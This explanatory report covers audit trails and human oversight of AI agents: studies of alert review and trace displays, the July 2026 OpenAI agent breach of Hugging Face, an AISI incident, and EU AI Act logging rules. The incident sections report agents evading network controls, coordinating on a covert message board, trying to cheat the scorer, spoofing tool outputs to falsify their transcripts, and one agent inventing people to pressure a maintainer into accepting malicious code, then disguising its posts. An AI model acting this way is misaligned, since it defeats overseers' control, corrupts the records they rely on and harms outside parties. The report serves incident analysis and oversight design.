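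About 13 of every 14 alerts are therefore false. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 21 hours a day, or nearly three people's working time. The check also misses one breach every two days, so the insurer would still need to read a sample of runs that raised no alert.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
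| 8.9% | 889 | 9.5 | 1% |
| 1.2% | 120 | 9.5 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

Raising the detection rate to 100% would find only one more breach every two days. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would save about 18 hours of work a day, and would probably make supervisors more attentive. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they saw more requests.

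### Intervening during a run

Some breaches happen too quickly for a supervisor to stop them. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) describes a system that uses the trail to intervene automatically. Each operation produces a signed OpenTelemetry span with extra fields, including the sensitivity of the data, the country whose rules apply and the agents that delegated the work. The system checks these fields against 25 rules and responds at one of five levels: allow, alert, flag, redirect or quarantine. Quarantine cuts the agent off from its messages, tools and network.

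The response depends on the violation and on the agent's recent history:

level = min(4, base + ⌊n / k⌋)

Here, base is the starting level for that type of violation, n is the agent's number of recent violations, and k is how many violations it takes to move up a level. The brackets mean rounding down. If a violation starts at level 1, an alert, and k is 2, the agent reaches level 2 after two violations, level 3 after four and quarantine after six.

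A circuit breaker also sends an agent straight into quarantine if it has more than 3k violations in a quarter of the usual time window, and only a human operator can reset the breaker. Under the formula, an agent that starts at level 1 reaches quarantine after 3k violations anyway, so the breaker seems mainly to add compulsory human review.

Pathak and Jain tested the system on five agents that processed online orders containing EU citizens' personal data. It prevented 98.3% of the 250 violations among 5,000 artificial operations. A monitoring dashboard with no automatic enforcement prevented 27.1% and took about 15 seconds to detect a violation. Three other enforcement systems prevented between 76.8% and 89.4%, but they had no access to the records of how data passed between agents.

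A second result is less convincing. Pathak and Jain report preventing 99.7% of violations in 12,000 more realistic traces, but the roughly 37 violations that got through are 0.3% of all the traces, so the share of violations prevented could be much lower.

The graduated levels greatly reduced false alarms. When the system could only allow or deny, its false-positive rate rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, because borderline cases became denials. For the insurer's 9,990 harmless runs a day, it would wrongly handle 889 instead of 110. Some of this gain may only shift work elsewhere, since someone may still have to review a borderline case that raises an alert.

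Graduated escalation suits an agent that keeps breaking rules. It would do little about the application with four exceptions, because no agent there had a history of violations. Each component acted once, within its approved scope. That case needs a rule about the whole chain, like those FORGE enforces.

### What people miss in a list of steps

When an alert does reach a person, the evidence is often a long list of steps with summaries. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested such displays in three studies of 12 people each at Microsoft Research. All the participants worked at a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carried out tasks in a web browser.

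In the first study, participants used the ordinary display while the agent worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

In another task, the agent's log listed three items as added to a food order, but the shopping cart contained only two. The participant believed the log, and reading it more carefully would not have helped because the log itself was wrong.

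The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. Each linked to screenshots, and the full trace was always available.

| Summary | Wrong answers that participants caught |
|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% |
| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can visit the right websites in a sensible order and still misread a price, and a flowchart of its actions would not show the mistake.

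### Faster reviews and more confidence

In the third study, the researchers added the checklist and assumptions to the ordinary trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used each display for four tasks, judging whether answers from an agent running on GPT-5 were correct.

The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is the number of standard deviations between two averages. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

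| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when participants correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy improved because they no longer rejected correct answers when using the new one. The time saving was also small, at about 12 seconds when averaged over all the tasks.

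These estimates are very uncertain because so few people took part. The confidence interval for the −0.65 includes zero, and the interval for the increase in misplaced confidence (0.01 to 1.88) only just excludes it.

The checklist may explain some of that confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a green tick. In an insurer's system, a tick beside "all exceptions reviewed" should come from a separate check of the records, never from the agent's report.

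### Where checking breaks down

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed 36 programmers through the whole process of checking an agent's work. Each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which those tests did not catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

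They fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects. Most participants did check the code, but many checks could not have revealed the problem.

| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

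The other two fixes came about in different ways. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. Rerunning the router in the insurance case would be a similarly useless check.

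Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect unresolved, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they took was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the difference presumably came from making the repair.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because the second group had only six people. If the effect is real, a supervisor who sees a dozen false alerts for every true one may not stay careful from one true alert to the next.

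Feedback may help people choose better checks. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

### Shortcuts in everyday work

Experienced users of coding agents take shortcuts too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers set limits for their agents beforehand, planned the work with them and reviewed the results afterwards. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, partly because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly.

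When reviewing the results, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did. This is risky because, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, agents' reports tend to resemble the plan more when the agent has abandoned it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Silent defects show how this can fail.
- They skimmed the code, explanations and summaries for anything odd.
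- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after deciding that the lines "looked legit".

The interviews, held in mid-2025, can't show how often these shortcuts led to missed errors. Supervisors will need some shortcuts, because nobody can read everything that agents produce. Several developers pointed out that the safety of relying on test results depends on how good the tests are.

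### Showing what an approval would do

Reviewers can also miss a breach because the approval request leaves out the relevant history. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, so the request looks harmless.

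They divided 80 volunteers among four displays. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that violated the user's instructions.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same details, with the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
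| The same facts as the full log, linked, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last display would show that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it. The reviewer would have to decide whether the user allowed this.

The evidence is stronger for providing the history than for any way of arranging it. The full log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the short description. Linking the facts was associated with a further drop of 7.9 points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. In the cases most like a joint breach, where the violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

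Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. People who rarely see an unsafe request would probably do worse.

The linked display also depends on software to find the consequence, so reviewers won't see one that the software misses. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, it cut the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. It therefore seems sensible to let software block the violations it can recognise and save human attention for cases that need judgement.

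### Graphs instead of logs

People seem to prefer provenance graphs to long logs. *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second agent turns a scientific agent's work into a graph as the work proceeds. Five experts used it on seven research tasks and rated its usability 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.51 for reading the raw dialogue, logs and code. They rated its interpretability 4.43.

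The comparison is shaky because one of the seven scores for raw logs is 0.8, although the scale starts at 1, so the experts may not have rated both on the same scale. The graphs also had 5 wrong links out of 125. In some cases, the second agent attached a new line of work to the end of an unrelated one, which made independent steps look like a sequence. A supervisor who followed such a link could blame a step that had no effect on the outcome.

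Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Atlas*. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two long runs, one in an ordinary workspace with a chat and a document viewer, and the other in Atlas, which shows the agent's decisions as a tree. Both interfaces contained the full transcript, including the options the agent had rejected. Participants gave Atlas a median of 6.0 out of 7 for making decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary workspace. They also reported a lower workload with Atlas, with a median of 8.8 on a 20-point scale compared with 12.0.

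The participants could have found the same facts in the ordinary transcript, so the layout apparently made them easier to notice. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings don't show whether people verified the work more accurately, but they report one encouraging case from a later trial. A participant had the impression from a chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but the tree showed that the agent had never retrieved the intended dataset.

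*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that reconstructs the graph afterwards for organisations that have only ordinary logs. It links two steps if the second explicitly refers to something the first produced, such as a filename. A language model can suggest further links, which the system keeps distinct from the exact ones. The prototype can also combine several runs in one graph, which might help the insurer find other applications that lost exceptions in the same way. Wu and colleagues demonstrate it on examples but have not tested it with users.

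None of this work on graphs measured how many errors people found. The studies by Grunde-McLaughlin, Dissanayake and Hossain and their colleagues did, and the flowchart was the least successful summary in the Grunde-McLaughlin study. A company shouldn't assume that supervisors who prefer a graph will catch more breaches with it.

### Do trails create an illusion of accountability?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that describing and summarising an agent's steps does not help people check its work effectively and creates an "illusion of accountability". An insurer could have a complete trail and a signed approval for every application, even though the people who signed had little chance of finding an error. A more polished display might make them more confident.

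The experiments give some evidence that better displays help. Reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see the history, and they may do slightly better still when someone has linked the relevant facts. But even with the best display Hossain and colleagues tested, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

A more promising approach is for supervisors to search the trail for answers to specific questions instead of reading it from start to finish. Liu and colleagues' attribution system works this way. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a framework for scientific agents, includes a read-only audit agent that answers questions about a finished run and must ground every claim in files that already exist. Supervisors can check the answer to a specific question, such as "Which exceptions did extraction flag, and which of them reached the router?", against the records, which they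 can't do for a vague one like "Does this application look fine?"

Someone still has to think of the right question, and many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed to do so. The insurer could reduce this problem by writing the questions when it writes each rule and having software answer the ones that need no judgement. The supervisor would then start out knowing that two counts differ and which three removals explain the difference.

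The criticism is therefore fair when the only safeguard is a person reading a list of steps. It is much weaker when software uses the same records to recount exceptions or block a transfer, because those checks don't depend on anyone's attention. A trail also lets people discover later that a reviewer was wrong.

An organisation can test whether its reviews work by planting known breaches among the alerts and counting how many its supervisors catch, much as Anthropic's study did with dangerous commands. The planted cases should include joint breaches and be as rare as real ones. Asking supervisors how confident they feel would take less effort but reveal very little.

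## What the trails showed in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators had much more evidence, including the agents' written reasoning, than an insurer's supervisor is likely to get, but they still could not settle some basic questions about what had happened. After Hugging Face made the breach public, OpenAI took four days to connect it with its own agents.

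OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both came out on 26 August. METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff wrote its report with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI started tens of thousands of runs and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since no model had solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages. They also got around the controls on internet access, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's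 systems. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The records investigators had

METR's team worked mainly from two sets of records.

| Record | Contents | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | About 1.2 million entries, which OpenAI copied on 20 July | Messages that agents sent through other channels, and any entries that agents had altered or deleted before the copy |
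| Transcripts | About 1,300 runs, with tool calls, results and reasoning | Times of individual actions, activity lost when an agent's container reset, and the ends of some runs |

The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. It could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself or query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

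The first set of transcripts was very incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for known signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. To test how complete the set was, METR took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages related to Hugging Face, it could find the author of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

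OpenAI then ran a much simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address, and found 1,196. METR learned only from this larger set that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. An organisation investigating a breach should probably select records by a plain rule like this one, because a search for known signs of a breach tends to miss the parts that nobody knows about yet.

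### Counting messages and agents

The reported figures are about 1,200 agents, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Each figure comes from a different method.

Most of the 1.2 million entries on the board were fragments of files, because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. METR reassembled the pieces and sorted the remaining entries by their wording. For 7 to 13 July, it counted:

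| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as telling others to wait | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Files | 5,161 |

These add up to about 75,000, so "over 70,000" is a cautious figure. About 75,000 more entries fitted no category, but most were probably pieces of files too.

The figure of about 1,200 agents is close to the 1,196 transcripts found by OpenAI's simple search. A search hit alone shows that an agent came across the board, not that it posted anything.

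The figure of 700 is the least certain because it depends on judgement. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and flag agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly useful to the attack, such as looking for exposed login details. An agent that joined in for a few minutes counts the same as one that coordinated others for a day. But only a large error would change the overall picture. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined the attack.

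### Matching messages to agents

Agents on the board chose their own names, and nothing stopped one agent from posting under another's. On 13 July, one agent apologised for accidentally impersonating another and triggering an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, a tiny share of the total. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

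METR therefore could not rely on the names. It took 100 random messages and had an AI model search the transcripts for the tool call that had written each one. The model found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a reset had wiped that part of the run. It found no author for the last one.

From this, METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. That claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since the 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts just below 95%. Because the transcripts have gaps, METR estimates that it could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

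The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, a gap that Shah and Kathrotia noted in other agent logs. Without times, nobody could tell which agent had discovered something and which had copied it. METR found some times where an agent happened to see a clock, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. METR tested this method by hiding known times and trying to predict them. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. This test favours busy stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere could be larger. OpenAI could have avoided this work by storing a timestamp with each tool call.

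METR could follow how work spread because messages, authors and times were connected. On 10 July, an agent calling itself 38148c found working Hugging Face login details and posted them. The next morning it found a first way into Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent reproduced the method and shared it. Hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon, a third agent, JAN183411, gained deeper access and began assigning work to others.

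METR also traced how agents delegated work. One agent, which the report calls PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to it. An agent started these delegation chains, and no human had authorised the work. The trail shows which agents passed work to which others, but only a causal test could show whether the attack would have gone ahead without a given agent.

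### Agents that altered their own transcripts

Dozens of agents worked on falsifying their records because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer.

Some agents found a way to make a command appear to run while something else happened. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". METR found at least 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls, about 7% of the total. The true number is probably higher, because the automatic search missed at least one case that METR already knew about.

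All the cases of deception that METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agent's preparations were still visible in its transcript. METR looked for subtler cases and found none, but can't rule them out. It also found no sign that agents had managed to change earlier parts of a transcript, although many had that goal.

A hash chain would not have helped, because the agents changed the result before the software recorded it. The better safeguard is a second record from a system that the agent can't reach, like the insurer's database log. More generally, if agents know or suspect that their records will affect their score, an organisation should expect some of them to tamper with those records.

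The two reports are hard to reconcile on this point. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors read. METR found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log, but OpenAI does not say that they do. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

Agents might also have altered the message board. METR saw several try to edit or delete messages and saw none succeed. But by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained much wider control of the system that held it. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely because the agents had little reason to make them.

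### Asking AI to read the trail

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so people couldn't read them all in six days. METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. People then checked selected passages.

The analysis contained serious mistakes. The model left out a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and METR did not notice for some time. In another case, it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to favor the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second review by the same model suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

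GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR did not catch it lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed. Using another company's model for at least part of the work would have been better, but OpenAI would have had to share confidential transcripts more widely.

The two reports disagree on some details that should be easy to establish. METR writes that 38148c found two working sets of login details on 10 July, while OpenAI reports 14. The discrepancy does not change the overall account, but it is a good reason to treat METR's more colourful anecdotes as provisional.

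### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face had to infer the agents' purpose from outside. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test, because Hugging Face might host the benchmark's datasets and solutions. OpenAI also says the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions.

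METR agrees that the agents wanted to cheat, but it thinks most were mainly after the scorer rather than solutions. It had a model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. Of these, 97 showed interest in learning about or reaching the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. The scorer seemed to be the main goal for about 60%, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Many already thought their own task was impossible, so a stolen solution would have been of little use to them.

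METR's account is probably closer to the truth because METR had the agents' reasoning. However, this reasoning is only the agents' own account of their motives, and METR did not have time to check the model's labels in detail. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that are mainly trying to find out how the scorer works.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs that the attackers had left on a code sandbox, according to skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks these down by day, with 7,677 (about 44%) on 11 July. But Hugging Face's summary describes a single autonomous agent, while METR found about 700. A victim's records can show in great detail what happened to its systems but give little idea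 of how many agents were involved or how they divided the work.

### Four days to connect two investigations

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym test whose agents are using a message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
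| 5 July | After an outage, responders find signs that an intruder has had administrator control of the package store, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its own data |
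| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved, and tells Hugging Face |

The records let responders discover the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board, or of how much it mattered, when the company dealt with the outage in early July. OpenAI repaired the package store and restarted the tests, and agents had a new board within about a day. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

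The alert on 19 July came from agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems, so it did not come from the attack on Hugging Face either. OpenAI says these agents played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Without this second problem, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

Once responders looked, three matching details settled the question. They found Hugging Face login credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account.

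The agents accidentally left some shared identifiers like those that Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose. More careful agents might have left fewer. Each company had only half of the evidence, so the two also had to talk to each other to compare the details. An organisation that discloses a breach could help by quickly sending a list of the accounts and addresses involved to likely sources of the breach, such as AI companies and cloud providers.

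### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI described plans to monitor the reasoning and actions of all its models that have access to tools, including during training and tests. It had previously focused on coding agents that its own staff used. The new system should notify people within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

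This last rule may be the most important change, because it would have required responders to stop the test on 27 June unless they could show that nothing was wrong. They knew about the message board but let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also plans to define who has the authority to stop a run and which signs of trouble responders must report to senior staff, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

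OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but it is easier to detect an incident after studying it. A page alone would not have been enough, because an alert did reach people in June. The monitoring also depends on agents continuing to write out their reasoning, and AISI's tests suggest that recent models need to do so less and less.

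By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that frontier training now runs without live internet access. A fast stop is useful against agents that can do serious damage within hours, but it would have made no difference in June because nobody gave the order.

### A smaller incident at the AI Security Institute

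AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had open internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

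On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI had, but the agents had been active since 25 July. The monitoring covered general network traffic and did not track the agents' actions in the exercise, so it caught the problem only after the fact. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens.

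Once the alert came, AISI had several advantages. One organisation held the transcripts, the team running the exercise began reading them within minutes, and there were only 122 to check. AISI could also search the other runs for similar behaviour, which is how it learned that one agent had left public messages for others, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

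The public traces would have been a poor substitute for the transcripts, because an outsider looking a week later could have seen only part of what happened. When someone challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, and AISI later worked with the hosting site, GitHub, to remove what the agent had left behind.

AISI still doesn't know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought it was in a simulation. The evidence in the transcripts is mixed. The answer affects how worrying the behaviour is, but the uncertainty did not delay the response, because AISI could stop the agent without knowing its intentions.

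### Late notice and incomplete disclosure

Investigations become harder as time passes. In a 2026 incident involving an Australian government portal, notice of the 18 June access came on 10 September, 84 days later, and a costly review of old records followed. An organisation that deletes its detailed logs after 60 days would have little left to review by then. An insurer that relies on outside agents or software should therefore keep its traces for longer than it expects a supplier to take to report a problem.

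Delays like this may be common. Manifold Security counted 59 disclosed incidents involving AI agents, with a median of 70 days to disclosure. The root cause was fully public in only 24% of them, about 14 incidents. Manifold sells security products, so it benefits if agents look dangerous and companies look secretive. The count also leaves out undisclosed incidents, so it is a poor guide to how long companies take to discover problems.

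Hugging Face disclosed its breach within a week, and detailed reports followed about six weeks later. That was comparatively fast, but Hugging Face was the victim and had its own reasons to go public. An AI company whose agents misbehave only on its own systems is under much less pressure to disclose it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies it investigates. It worried that a harsh report on OpenAI might discourage other companies from letting investigators in, and it says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing before any incident which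 records an outside investigator will get and who decides what to remove from the report.

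## Legal duties to keep records, and who answers for a breach

OpenAI chose to let METR read its agents' transcripts and decided which dates the investigation covered. Some companies will soon have a legal duty to keep records of what their AI systems do, mainly under the EU's AI Act. But the Act leaves the contents of those records largely open, and a company could probably comply and still be unable to explain a joint breach.

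### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has detailed rules for AI systems with "high-risk" uses, such as scoring credit applications or filtering CVs. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act never names AI agents, so an agent is high-risk if it is put to a high-risk use. Systems that don't materially influence decisions can be exempt, but a company would struggle to claim this exemption for an agent that acts on its own conclusions.

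The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds its own agents can be both.

| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider |
| 13 | Explain to deployers how to collect and interpret the logs | Provider |
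| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it and stop it | Provider |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider |
| 26 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it | Deployer |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it once it is on the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The Act lists fields to record only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. A company whose agents score credit applications has no such list, so it has to decide for itself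 whether to record who approved a decision.

Article 14 mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Kolhe (2026), in *The Attribution Gap*, argues that this requires more than a button on a screen, because an agent whose credential stays valid until the task ends can carry on after someone has told it to stop. The supervisor needs to be able to withdraw the credential during the task, and the receiving service has to refuse it from then on. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for managing such credentials, but the technical point is sound.

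The application with four exceptions would probably fall outside these rules because it was commercial, and the Act covers insurance risk assessment and pricing only for individuals' life and health insurance. Help Net Security lists insurance pricing as a high-risk use without mentioning this limit. The rules would apply if the insurer used the same components to assess people for life insurance.

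### Whether six months is long enough

Keeping records for six months would have been enough for the incident at the Australian government portal, where notice took 84 days, but it would often be too short for insurance. Suppose a customer claims for a fire ten months after buying a policy, and the insurer refuses to pay in full because the application misstated the floor area. A record showing that the insurer's own agent had noticed the discrepancy and accepted it would help the customer a great deal, but the insurer might have deleted it by then.

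Six months is the minimum. Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so a life insurer should probably keep its logs for much longer. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation they already maintain under financial-services law, which may have its own time limits.

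### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not prescribe a log format or require logs to be tamper-evident. An unsigned log can still have value as evidence, since a supervisor can often check it against another system's records. A Help Net Security writer, who is building a tool that signs agents' logs, goes too far in arguing that a log has no such value if someone could have silently altered it. The writer also suggests that any well-designed scheme of signed and chained receipts would meet the aim of Article 12, but signatures can't supply details that nobody recorded.

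The Act also does not explicitly require records of which agent did what, or who delegated the work. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* translates Article 12 into engineering practices, such as logging each use of the model, watching for gradual changes in the data, and giving each training run an identifier so that engineers can reconstruct how they produced the model. These practices suit a single model better than several agents that pass work to one another.

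*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised, and a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls may not show any of these. This reading is reasonable, because a log that omits the main risks does little to help anyone identify them. However, Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a company could argue that its tool-call log meets that standard.

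Another gap is that providers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their control. If loss reconciliation looks up old claims through an outside service, the log that explains a wrong match may belong to the company that runs the service. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs, with an exception for some free and open-source tools. The insurer could use such an agreement to secure access to the logs, but it would have to do so before the breach.

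### When the rules start, and the missing standards

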